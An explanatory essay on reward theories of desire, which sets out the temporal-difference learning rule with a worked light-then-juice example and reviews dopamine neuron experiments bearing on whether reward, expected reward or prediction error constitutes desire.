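# Reward or prediction error: which signal constitutes desire on reward theories of desire

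## What reward theories of desire say, and the three signals in a reward learner

To desire something is to want it, whether it is a cup of tea, a friend's recovery or a win for the home team. Philosophers disagree about what wanting consists in. A person who wants tea tends to put the kettle on, enjoy the thought of a cup and keep noticing the tin on the shelf, and most theorists treat one of these tendencies as the essence of desire. Reward theorists instead hold that to want something is to treat it as a reward. By a reward, they mean whatever drives the kind of learning by which a dog comes to sit on command because biscuits have followed sitting.

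Timothy Schroeder developed the view in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly extended it to moral psychology in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Both books rely on the science of learning from reward, whose mathematics complicates any attempt to explain desire by it. In the standard models, the learner learns from the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. This error can be zero when a reward arrives and large when none does. A philosopher who explains desire by reward, and reward by learning, therefore has three quantities to choose from: the incoming reward, the expected reward, and the prediction error.

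### The formula

According to Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire a state of affairs P (such as one's drinking tea) for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward". Pober (2024) quotes this definition in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* as the starting point for his rival version.

"Reward" has a technical meaning here. Schroeder writes that "what makes something a reward is that it triggers a specific sort of learning". He means reinforcement, which makes a creature more likely to repeat, in similar circumstances, what it did just before the reward. People earn ordinary rewards and know they are getting them, but a reward in this sense requires no effort, and the learning it triggers requires no foresight or awareness.

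Reward theories use the verb "constitute" because nothing is a reward by itself. A gold star, for example, is a reward for some children but not for others. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, a thesis defending Schroeder's view, lists three things that are usually true of an agent who constitutes P as a reward. If P follows some behaviour, the agent becomes more disposed to behave that way again. The agent is disposed to feel pleasure when P comes about. And if the agent represents P as having come about, its brain or equivalent produces a learning signal, which is an internal signal that strengthens or weakens the agent's dispositions. Tan follows Schroeder in holding that only the disposition to produce the learning signal is essential, and that it explains the other two.

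Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the idea with Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner approaches, he takes a matching step back, she smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then the smile, or something it signifies, was a reward for him, and he desires something, probably her approval. He need not have thought about any of this or known beforehand that he cared.

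A representation of P triggers the signal, so a convincing false report that the home team had won should trigger it just as a real win would. Arpaly and Schroeder also have an account of aversion, which they tie to a punishment system running in parallel with the reward system. The same puzzle about signals arises for both systems, but it is simpler to follow for reward.

### Why action and pleasure will not do

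Schroeder set out to replace the view that desires are dispositions to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call this the main dogma about desire, one that philosophers presuppose in many debates and rarely defend in detail. In its careful form, the view holds that an organism desires P if it is disposed to do whatever it believes likely to bring P about. The condition about belief excludes mere tics, such as the stutter of a woman who is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Schroeder's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Desire* (2009), includes a counterexample from Dennis Stampe that this condition does not exclude. A tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, so the view wrongly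 implies that he wants one.

Warren Quinn's Radioman is the best-known case of this sort. Radioman is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people who hear the story deny that he wants the radios on. Reward theorists can agree, since nothing in the story suggests that a radio's being on produces any reward-based learning in him. But the case does not favour them in particular, because philosophers who think that desiring a thing means seeing some good in it also use it, as Lauria and Deonna note. Pober adds an awkward variation, in which Radioman's reward system does produce the right signal when a radio comes on, but he still feels nothing and sees no point in it. A reward theorist seems bound to say that this man wants the radios on.

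According to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's strongest argument against the action theory is that habits and intentions also move people, so moving people cannot be what distinguishes desire. He also argues from desires that no action could serve, such as a desire never to have been born, or a desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Defenders of the action theory can reply that these are wishes, not true desires, or that the dispositions to act exist but sensible people never act on them. Tan uses a more extreme case, the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that Galen Strawson invented in 1994. They cannot move, but sunshine delights them and storms frighten them. If sunshine is a reward for a Weather Watcher, something can be a reward for a creature that has no behaviour to reinforce.

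Strawson meant his creatures to support a different theory, on which to desire P is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that P, and displeasure in its seeming that not-P. Schroeder rejects this theory too. He argues that mild depression reduces pleasure more than desire. For example, a depressed father may get little joy from his children's successes but want them no less. His other reason is that reinforcement often happens without awareness, whereas pleasure, he assumes, is always conscious.

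Tan cites two experiments. In 1991 Lamb and colleagues gave hospitalised heroin addicts a daily dose of morphine without telling them how large it was. By Wednesday the subjects could tell what sort of week it was, and to earn the same dose on each of the last two days they had to press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They did so for as little as 3.75 milligrams, but not for saline. In a separate study, subjects got no pleasure from a 3.75-milligram dose and rated it as worthless. Also in 1991, Berridge and Valenstein made rats eat by electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. The rats sought out the food and ate it, but without the tongue movements and paw-licking that rats show when they like a taste. The psychologist Kent Berridge describes such animals as "wanting" food without "liking" it.

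These results are good evidence that people and rats will work for things that bring them no pleasure. They are weaker evidence about reward in the technical sense, because the small dose of morphine is classed as a reward on the grounds that the addicts worked for it, and Tan had just set aside working for something as inessential. The experiments also measured pleasure on receipt, whereas Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, locates the pleasure in imagining that P. An addict might well enjoy imagining a dose that gives him no pleasure when he receives it. Nor does everyone accept that pleasure has to be conscious. Peter Carruthers, in The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), counts as unconscious pleasure the signals that sugar and fat in the gut send to structures beneath the cortex. So the case against pleasure is suggestive at best, and Schroeder has to rely more on his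 positive case.

### Desire as a natural kind

The positive case rests on a method in which the familiar features of a thing fix what we are talking about, and science discovers its nature. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that many words work this way. For example, people knew water by its look and its uses long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and H₂O is water even when it isn't clear or doesn't quench thirst. Schroeder treats "desire" as such a word. Pober shares this method, calls it natural kindism, and traces it to Paul Griffiths's 1997 work on emotion.

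In Pober's description, the procedure begins with the stereotype of desire, which is the causal role everyone associates with it, above all moving people to act. The investigator then looks for what plays that role in the brain. If one unified system does so across humans, and perhaps across other species, then desires are states of that system. If two quite different things fill the role between them, the concept may have to be abandoned, much as "jade" turned out to cover two minerals. Arpaly and Schroeder require only that a natural kind be one scientists find useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena.

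Schroeder thinks that there is one such system. He argues that the reward system, a set of dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain together with the structures they connect to, is the single common cause of the things people associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some aspects of thought and attention. On his reading, it produces learning. Tan supports this with a 2001 experiment in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone of a certain frequency and then stimulated the dopamine cells. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to pick up that frequency better. When the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there, this did not happen. "Learning" is broad here, since the signal can strengthen a disposition to hear as well as a disposition to act. This partly answers the worry about the Weather Watchers.

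If desires are states of a learning system, they have their familiar effects on action and feeling only contingently. A creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Schroeder concedes in his encyclopedia article that this is hard to accept, and that before considering the evidence, learning-based theories are the least credible of those he surveys. People don't usually get the concept of desire from learning about reinforcement. Readers who think that concept already ties desire to acting and feeling will reject learning-based theories for this reason.

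Reviewers have raised two other objections. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* objects that Schroeder slides between two senses of "reward". For learning theorists, reward is a cause of reinforcement, while in the everyday sense a reward is something one is given and wanted to have. Schroeder infers the nature of desire from the nature of reward in the learning theorists' sense, and this inference works only if the two senses coincide. That is a fair complaint about one strand of his argument. The argument from a common cause does not depend on the word "reward", but a review of *In Praise of Desire*, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, identifies a weak point in it. People with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine system is failing, lose motivation, and rats engineered to have no working dopamine system will starve unless someone feeds or stimulates them. One would expect this if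 desires are states of the dopamine system, but also if some desires arise elsewhere in the brain, say from judgments about what would be best, and merely pass through that system on their way to action.

Nobody in this debate ties desire to dopamine itself. Tan says explicitly that other mechanisms could play the same role, and Pober describes the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the computation between them. The details of that computation therefore matter a good deal.

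### Dretske and Morillo

Two philosophers came close to the view before Schroeder. One was Fred Dretske, who wanted to show in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) how a creature's reasons could explain what it does when nerve signals already explain each movement. He distinguishes what triggers a process from what arranged things so that the process would happen. A drop in temperature triggers the thermostat, but the electrician who wired it explains why the drop turns on the heater and not the washing machine. In animals, learning sets up these connections. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the role of desire in this learning. Suppose an internal state indicates how things are outside, and a movement made in that state brings about a result R. A pure desire for R is the tendency of such episodes to build a link from the state to the movement, so desire is whatever makes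 R reinforcing. Dretske did not develop this into a full theory of desire, and Lauria and Deonna count him among those who see desire as motivation, but Schroeder describes his own theory as a development of Dretske's.

Carolyn Morillo used the natural-kind method before Schroeder, in "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990). She argued that desires explain actions non-trivially, so a desire must be distinct from the action and from the tendency to perform it. She then turned to neuroscience to find what explains action, and settled on the reward system's release of dopamine, which gives rise to action together with belief. She identified that release with pleasure and so concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder accepts the common cause she found but denies that it is pleasure. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the reward system, and rats that have lost the system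 still seem to enjoy tastes, so he takes the system's activity to be one normal cause of pleasure. Morillo also takes desires to be events, which begin and end, while Schroeder does not.

### Intrinsic, standing and occurrent desires

The reward theory covers intrinsic desires, which are desires for something at least partly for its own sake. A commuter's desire for the train to be on time is instrumental, because the commuter wants this as a means to getting home. Arpaly and Schroeder also describe realizer desires, which are for things that would be an instance of what one wants rather than a means to it. For example, Juan has a realizer desire for his partner to smile if he wants her approval and her smiling is a way of giving it. Arpaly and Schroeder set aside instrumental and realizer desires because they hold that intrinsic desires and beliefs together account for both.

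Desires can also be standing or occurrent. A standing desire is one that a person has even while asleep or under anaesthetic. Someone who has wanted new skates since October still wants them while she sleeps, although the desire has no effect on her then. An occurrent desire is one that is affecting a person now, for example by drawing her attention to a shop window or moving her to go in. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that standing desires are dispositions to have them. Schroeder thinks that calling the lasting state a desire fits ordinary thinking better, since that state explains why the shop window caught her eye.

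His theory is therefore about standing desires, and he does not identify a desire with any burst of brain activity. To desire P is to be organised so that representations of P, if they occur, will contribute to a learning signal, though they may never occur. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which is there whether lit or unlit. A representation of P flips the switch, and the learning signal is the light.

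The restriction makes hunger harder to explain. Hunger comes and goes, and so does the appeal of bread, so a wish for bread is a poor candidate for a stable intrinsic desire. Late in *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder treats it as instrumental. On his view, the hungry person wants, for its own sake, that the body stay near certain set points, such as the one for blood sugar, which nuclei in the hypothalamus monitor. The reviewer of the book found it a stretch to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to that end.

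### The computation

Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience describe reward learning with a small set of equations, usually taken from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The learner moves through a series of situations, or states, and at each step receives some amount of reward, possibly none. It also keeps an estimate, for each state, of how much reward is still to come.

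Haas's introduction for philosophers, *Reinforcement learning*, uses coffee to illustrate the difference between reward and this estimate. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high expected value because it is a step toward drinking. This contrast resembles the one between intrinsic and instrumental desire, but the resemblance breaks down for signals that are not means to anything. The chime that announces an incoming train has a high expected value for a commuter on the platform, but the commuter does not want the chime as a way of bringing the train. Pober gives much the same reason for not equating such cues with objects of instrumental desire.

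Two lines give the rule for learning the estimates:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the state the learner is leaving and s′ is the state it is entering. The reward input, r, is the amount of reward that arrives between the two. V(s) is the expected reward, the learner's current estimate of all the reward still to come from s, and V(s′) is the same estimate for s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight; at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. The prediction error is δ. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single error moves the estimate. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old V(s).

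The sum r + γV(s′) is an estimate of what s was worth, made one step later and with more information. The difference between this estimate and the old one, V(s), is δ, the amount by which the old estimate was off. If things turn out better than the learner expected, δ is positive and the learner raises V(s), and if they turn out worse, δ is negative and the learner lowers it.

The rule can correct a prediction before the outcome is known. Haas takes an example from a 1988 paper by Sutton. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent. If on Tuesday she puts it at 60 per cent, she already has reason to think Monday's figure was too high. In the terms above, r is 0, because nothing has happened yet, and δ is 60 minus 90, or −30 points. With α at 0.5, Monday's estimate drops to 75 per cent. The method is called temporal-difference learning because it uses a later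 prediction to correct an earlier one.

Many learners of this kind have two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic stores the values V. It receives the current state, the next state and the reward r, and uses them to compute δ and correct its estimates. The actor chooses actions. It receives the current state and, after each action, δ. In a simple version, it stores a number for every action in every state, tends to pick actions with high numbers, and adds a fraction of δ to the number for the action it has just taken. The actor never receives r, so an action that brings exactly the reward the critic predicted leaves the actor unchanged, however large that reward is.

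The designer of a machine decides what r will be, but animals have no designer, and the world does not give them reward through a separate channel. An animal tastes an apple or feels the warmth of an embrace, and something in the animal has to give these perceptions a value. Haas reports that Juechems and Summerfield call this the paradox of reward, and that how the conversion happens is still debated. This gap is important for the reward theory because "constituting P as a reward" sounds like a description of exactly this step, in which a perception is turned into r. Arpaly and Schroeder, however, define the phrase by its connection with the learning signal, which is δ.

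### A light, then juice

A small example shows the difference. From time to time a light comes on without warning, and a little later the learner gets a drink of juice worth 1. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let every estimate start at 0. Pober discusses a well-known experiment with the same structure, in which monkeys saw a light and got apple juice, although they also had to press a lever. Here the juice comes whatever the learner does, so only the critic matters.

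The learner computes an error twice on each trial, once when the light comes on and once when the juice arrives. When the light comes on, there is no reward, so r = 0. The value before the light is fixed at 0 and the value of the light is V(light), so the error is 0 + V(light) − 0, or V(light). When the juice arrives, r = 1 and no further reward is due, so the error is 1 + 0 − V(light), or 1 − V(light). The learner adds half of this second error to V(light) before the next trial.

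| Trial | V(light) at the start | r at the light | δ at the light | r at the juice | δ at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice comes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the light has no learned value, so the juice is a complete surprise. By the third trial, most of the error occurs at the light. Once learning is complete, all of it occurs at the light and none at the juice. If the juice then fails to come, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1, and V(light) falls back to 0.5.

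The two errors in each row add up to the reward the learner got on that trial, which is 1 in the first four rows and 0 in the last. With γ = 1 they must, because V(light) is added in one error and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. Learning changes only the timing of the error, which moves from the juice to the light that predicts it.

The error stops at the light because nothing earlier predicts the light, which is why the value before the light is held at 0. If a bell always rang shortly before the light, and the learner could attach a value to the bell, the error of 0.5 at the light on trial 2 would raise the bell's value from 0 to 0.25. After enough trials, the whole error would occur at the bell and none at the light.

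Pober describes prediction error as the expected reward minus the received reward, which would make a pleasant surprise negative. But he goes on to use the same signs as the table, positive for rewards that exceed expectation and negative for those that fall short. Midbrain dopamine neurons appear to follow much the same pattern.

### Which signal?

Arpaly and Schroeder explain desire in terms of reward, and reward in terms of a learning signal. In the table, reward and the learning signal have different values. When the trained learner sees the light, which is not a reward, r is 0 and the learning signal is 1. When it gets its juice a moment later, r is 1 and the learning signal is 0. If we read the theory naively, as saying that the learner desires whatever produces the learning signal, it would imply that the learner wants juice on the first trial and the light by the hundredth.

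The desires in question are standing ones, and that reading mistakes them for momentary signals. Each r and δ in the table lasts only a moment, but the organisation that produces them persists between trials. If the trained learner gets juice with no light beforehand, the value before the juice is 0, r is 1, and δ is 1 again. So although juice produces no error on the occasion in the fourth row, the learner is still organised so that unannounced juice would produce one.

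The distinction rules out the naive reading but doesn't settle which signal matters, because each of the three signals depends on a lasting structure in the learner. One part of the learner turns the taste of juice into r = 1, and it was there before the first trial. Another part stores what the light predicts, and it was empty until the learner had tasted juice. The subtraction that yields δ uses the outputs of both. These structures can vary independently. For example, a creature that has never tasted juice may be able to turn the taste into reward but have no expectation of it. Pober, who identifies desire with expected reward, denies that such a creature wants juice yet.

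The choice of signal also affects the strength of desires. Schroeder's encyclopedia article mentions one option for a learning-based theory, on which a desire is as strong as the learning its apparent satisfaction would cause. In the table, the same juice causes an error of 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and then none. So either the desire for juice weakens as the learner gets better at predicting juice, or its strength has to be measured against some fixed level of expectation, or the reward input measures it rather than the error.

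The learner in the fourth row wants juice, if it wants anything. Any of three facts could make that true: juice still enters the computation as r = 1, the light now raises the expected reward to 1, or juice would still produce an error if it came without warning.

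## What dopamine neurons report

The dopamine neurons of the reward system lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. They send long fibres to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. They usually fire a few times a second, but occasionally they fire a quick burst or fall nearly silent for a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call these brief changes phasic. Dopamine levels also rise and fall more slowly, in a wider range of motivating situations. The claim that dopamine carries the prediction error concerns the phasic changes.

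### Juice that comes and juice that does not

For about ten years, Wolfram Schultz and his co-workers recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, combined those recordings with the mathematics of temporal-difference learning. When a monkey touched a small piece of apple or got a little fruit juice in its mouth, most of its dopamine neurons fired a burst. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not have this effect.

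In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At the start of training, the dopamine neurons fired in a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey was reaching for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the burst had moved to the light. The juice no longer changed the neurons' firing. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired well below their usual rate exactly when the juice would have come. Each kind of response appeared in between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons.

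The burst, the lack of response and the dip match the errors of 1, 0 and −1 in the juice example. The dip is the hardest to explain without expectation, because nothing happens to the monkey at that moment and the light came on more than a second earlier. A neuron that carried only the reward input would keep firing at its usual rate, because r is 0 then, as at any other idle moment. Since dopamine neurons fire less instead, something inside the monkey must keep track of when juice is due.

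Mirenowicz and Schultz (1994), in *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons*, had already shown that the neurons' response to a reward depends on whether it is unexpected. They compared drops of liquid that two monkeys got outside any task with drops that the monkeys earned, both while learning a task and once they knew it. In later recordings from trained monkeys, juice that came half a second early or late caused a burst again. Late juice also left a dip at the usual time, as the model predicts, but early juice did not. The simplest version of the model wrongly predicts a dip after early juice too, because in that version the light goes on predicting juice at the usual time even if the monkey has already had it. The monkeys seem to have dropped the expectation once the juice came, so a realistic model needs to take in more of the situation than the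 time since the light.

The neurons respond alike to apple and juice, so their firing amounts to a single number. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal guided by that number alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, and they infer that other parts of the brain register which reward has come. Anyone who locates desire in these neurons therefore needs something else to determine what the desire is for. New objects also cause bursts, though for most objects the bursts stop after a few presentations. These bursts fit the theory less well, since a new object need not bring any reward.

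These recordings all measure the output of the computation. To compute the error, dopamine neurons would also have to receive r and the change in expected reward. Schultz and colleagues draw both as inputs to the VTA, but they offer this wiring as a hypothesis.

### Error or mere pairing?

The burst might move to the light for a simpler reason. The light had repeatedly come before juice, and the neurons might respond to anything that has often preceded a reward, with no error involved. Psychologists can separate these two explanations using blocking, which Leon Kamin described in the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. Then a sound accompanies the light, and food still follows. The rat learns little or nothing about the sound, even though it has preceded food many times, because the light already predicted the food and so the food was not surprising.

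In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) ran this test on two monkeys while recording from their dopamine neurons. The monkeys saw pictures on a screen. Juice followed picture A but not picture B. Once the monkeys had learned this, the experimenters showed a new picture, X, together with A, and another, Y, together with B. Juice now followed both pairs. X and Y therefore preceded juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after B and Y. Finally, the experimenters occasionally showed X or Y alone, without juice.

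The monkeys licked the spout when they expected juice. In the two seconds after a picture appeared, they licked for a median of 323 milliseconds if it was Y and 0 if it was X. Their eyes settled on all four pictures, so they had not overlooked X. The neurons showed the same difference. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y and not to X, 16 responded to both, 30 responded to neither, and none responded only to X. Thirteen of the 16 had also responded to B before it ever preceded juice, so Waelti and colleagues suspect that these neurons were reacting to the pictures' resemblance rather than to a learned prediction.

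The experimenters also looked at the moment when juice arrived or should have arrived.

| What happened | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons that responded |
|---|---|---|
| Juice after B, which had never brought juice | positive | 11 of 13 rose |
| No juice after A | negative | 8 of 10 fell |
| Juice in early trials with A and X | near zero | 9 of 38 rose |
| Juice in early trials with B and Y | positive | 19 of 38 rose |
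| No juice after X alone | near zero | 1 of 85 fell |
| No juice after Y alone | negative | 30 of 85 fell |
| Juice after X alone | positive | 3 of 3 rose |

Pairing alone cannot explain these results, because X and Y had the same history of pairing with juice. But the evidence for prediction error is a pattern across the population, and not every neuron behaved as the equation requires. Only half of the neurons responded to the surprising juice after B and Y, and about a third fired less when no juice followed Y. Waelti and colleagues also tested only neurons that responded to free juice, which left out 20 to 25 per cent of the dopamine neurons they found.

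### Making dopamine neurons fire

A recording can show that dopamine rises and falls with the error, but not that the rest of the brain learns from it. To show that, experimenters have to control the neurons, which optogenetics has let them do since the 2000s. They add a gene that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch those neurons on with laser light sent through a fibre in the animal's head.

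Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used this method to undo blocking in rats. The rats learned that a sound signaled sugar water at a port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound before the same sugar water. Normally the rats would learn little about the lamp. But in one group, a one-second train of laser pulses made VTA dopamine neurons fire each time the sugar water arrived. One comparison group lacked the genetic change that made the neurons sensitive to light. Another had the change but received the laser pulses between trials.

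A day later, the experimenters flashed the lamp alone. On the first trial, the rats whose dopamine neurons had fired with the sugar water spent more time at the port than either comparison group. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Stronger evidence came from tests in which a learned response should fade. When the experimenters replaced the sugar water with plain water, or left it out, most rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats whose dopamine neurons fired at the usual time of the reward went to the port less than they originally had, but more than the other rats did, and some of this difference remained the next day without the laser.

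Steinberg and colleagues conclude that the laser mimicked a prediction error. But the laser may instead have made the sugar water more rewarding, so that the rats learned from a real prediction error because the reward was better than expected. To test this, they stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which is some evidence against this explanation.

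The two explanations are hard to separate because of the algebra. Suppose the laser contributes some amount c. Then

(r + c) + γV(s′) − V(s) = [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + c.

Whether the laser adds to the reward input or to the prediction error after it is computed, the total is the same, so the learner learns the same thing. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if the laser does something other than add a constant.

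In *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022) tried to separate them by stimulating dopamine neurons during both stages of a blocking experiment. If food is worth 1 and the laser works as an extra reward worth 0.5, the rats will come to expect 1.5 after the first cue during the first stage. When a second cue accompanies the first in the next stage, they get the 1.5 they expect, so there is no error and they learn nothing about the new cue. If the laser instead makes the neurons burst regardless of what the rats expect, the rats should still learn about the new cue from the burst.

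The experiment used 36 rats in four groups. Rats that had stimulation with the food in both stages learned about the added cue. They spent almost as large a share of their time at the food port during that cue as during an unblocked control cue, with a gap of 0.4 percentage points. In the three comparison groups, the gap was at least 10 points. This is evidence that the laser neither acts as an ordinary extra reward nor merely adds a constant to the error. If it only added a constant, the rats would learn to expect 1.5, and the natural error of −0.5 would cancel the added 0.5. To produce this result, the laser must override the subtraction, which is plausible if the light forces the neurons to fire despite inhibition from other cells.

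The paper was a preprint, and its main finding is that two cues did not differ in one small group. But *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025), a commentary in *Current Biology*, describes a new study with the same conclusion, that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error and not simply by changing how the animal values the reward. Usypchuk and colleagues still allow that some dopamine neurons might signal reward itself, or that stimulation might work as a reward when an animal has to act to get it.

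Rats will press a bar for electrical stimulation of pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often in preference to food or sex. This behavior fits both the view that dopamine is itself the reward and the view that it signals prediction error. An actor-critic learner would behave in the same way because its actor learns from the error alone, whether the critic computed it or an electrode produced it. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a similar case in monkeys. Experimenters stimulated the monkeys' dopamine neurons along with juice after one picture, and gave juice alone after another. The dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to the first picture, and over 20 to 25 repetitions the monkeys came to choose it. An artificial error would produce both changes by raising the first picture's expected reward.

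### Where expectation comes in, and where reward might

If dopamine neurons carry the result of a subtraction, other neurons should supply what is subtracted, and some of these appear to lie beside the dopamine neurons. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, about 60 per cent of VTA neurons release dopamine, and most of the others release GABA, a chemical that inhibits the cells it reaches. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* describes recordings from these GABA neurons by Cohen and colleagues. The neurons became active after a cue, in proportion to the reward it predicted, and stayed active until the outcome. Their activity did not depend on whether the reward then came. In this they behaved much like V(light) in the juice example.

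Eshel and colleagues showed in 2015 that expectation reduces the dopamine response by subtraction rather than division. For example, if an expectation cuts the response to a reward of 2 down to 1, subtraction would cut the response to a reward of 8 to 7, while division would cut it to 4. The temporal-difference equation requires subtraction. Experimenters also switched the GABA neurons on and off with light and found that they inhibit the dopamine neurons by subtraction.

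The activity of GABA neurons doesn't perfectly match expected reward. *Distinct Signaling by Ventral Tegmental Area Glutamate, GABA, and Combinatorial Glutamate-GABA Neurons* reports measurements of whole groups of VTA cells, in which the GABA neurons responded to cues for reward but more strongly to cues for its absence. Expected reward should be higher after a cue for reward. Perhaps these measurements blend cells that do different things, and only some of them supply V.

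The reward input has proved harder to find. A neuron that carried r would respond to juice equally whether or not the animal expected it, and would not respond to the light. It would also have to reflect what the juice is worth to the animal at the time, not just its taste. Schultz and colleagues note that this value varies with the animal's internal state.

One way to look for r is to record from the neurons that connect to dopamine neurons. Biologists find these neurons with a modified rabies virus, which passes from a dopamine neuron to the cells that feed directly into it. *Neuroanatomy goes viral!* describes how this tracing in mice revealed inputs from many more brain regions than anyone had known of. The lateral hypothalamus, which is involved in feeding, sends input to the VTA in particular, so it is a natural place to look. Tian and colleagues (2016) combined tracing with recording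 and found that signals of reward and expectation both reach dopamine neurons from several brain areas, and that many single input neurons carry a mixture of the two. So the subtraction seems to begin before the signals reach the dopamine neurons.

Another group of VTA neurons releases both GABA and glutamate, a chemical that excites other cells. These neurons respond to outcomes and not to the cues that predict them, which is half of what r requires. But they also respond to unpleasant outcomes, and their activity changes when a reward differs from what was predicted. So their signal is neither specific to reward nor unsubtracted.

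Nobody has yet found a pathway that carries only r, but that doesn't show that the brain lacks a reward input. The computation needs some measure of reward, and cells of several types could carry it together. Dopamine neurons come close to carrying r when a reward arrives without warning, because the error then equals r. This is mixed evidence for identifying desire with the reward input, since the brain probably computes with such a quantity, but experimenters have so far seen it clearly only when the reward was unexpected.

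### Errors about things other than reward

In the standard account, the error is a single number that measures how much more or less reward there is than expected. If an animal expects one flavour of milk and gets another that it likes just as much, the error is zero. Several experiments suggest that dopamine is involved in learning from such surprises too. Chang, Gardner and colleagues briefly suppressed dopamine neurons in rats when something unexpected happened. This stopped the rats from learning both when the surprise was extra reward and when it was only a change to a flavour of equal value.

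*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which experimenters stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events follow which. "Model-free" learning here means attaching a value to a cue without storing what the cue leads to. The rats learned that the cue led to a particular later event, whether or not that event was a reward, but the cue did not acquire value of its own.

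This changes how one might interpret the behavior of the rats that went to the port when the lamp flashed. Perhaps the dopamine burst made the lamp itself valuable to them, as one would expect from the critic's equations. Or perhaps it taught them that the lamp leads to sugar water, and they went because they wanted sugar water. A rat would spend the same amount of time at the port either way. One way to distinguish these explanations is to make the sugar water unpleasant afterwards. Rats that respond to the lamp because they expect sugar water should then stop, whereas a stored value for the lamp should take longer to change.

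Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed in 2018 that dopamine carries a general prediction error. On their view, the brain predicts many features of what comes next, such as the taste, smell and amount of a reward, and dopamine neurons signal errors about all of them. An old difficulty for this idea is that a dopamine neuron responds in much the same way to apple and to juice. If the signal is the same for different kinds of surprise, it is hard to see how other brain areas could learn which feature was wrongly predicted. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) reply in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that the pattern of activity across many neurons carries this information. Neurons that look alike on average might still differ enough as a group to indicate whether the flavour or the amount was unexpected.

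Other researchers accept that dopamine neurons carry reward prediction errors but drop the idea that they all carry the same one. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues described the neurons as fairly uniform, but anatomists have since found differences among them. For example, *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* shows that these neurons receive their own set of inputs. In 2024 Lee and colleagues built a model in which each dopamine neuron carries a reward prediction error for particular features of the animal's situation. One neuron's error might depend on where the animal is, and another's on what it has just seen. A neuron in this model could respond to a cue when its neighbours do not and still be computing a reward prediction error.

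This account departs less from the standard view than the sensory account does. The error is still the difference between received and predicted reward, but there is no longer a single error for the whole brain. This still complicates a theory of desire based on a single learning signal, because one event might raise the signal in some neurons and lower it in others.

### Causes and values

Jeong and colleagues challenged the error account more directly in 2022. In their model, ANCCR, animals learn backwards from important events such as rewards, rather than forwards from cues as in temporal-difference learning. The animal works out what tends to come before the event and treats that as a likely cause. Based on measurements of dopamine release, Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine conveys these causal associations and only sometimes looks like a prediction error.

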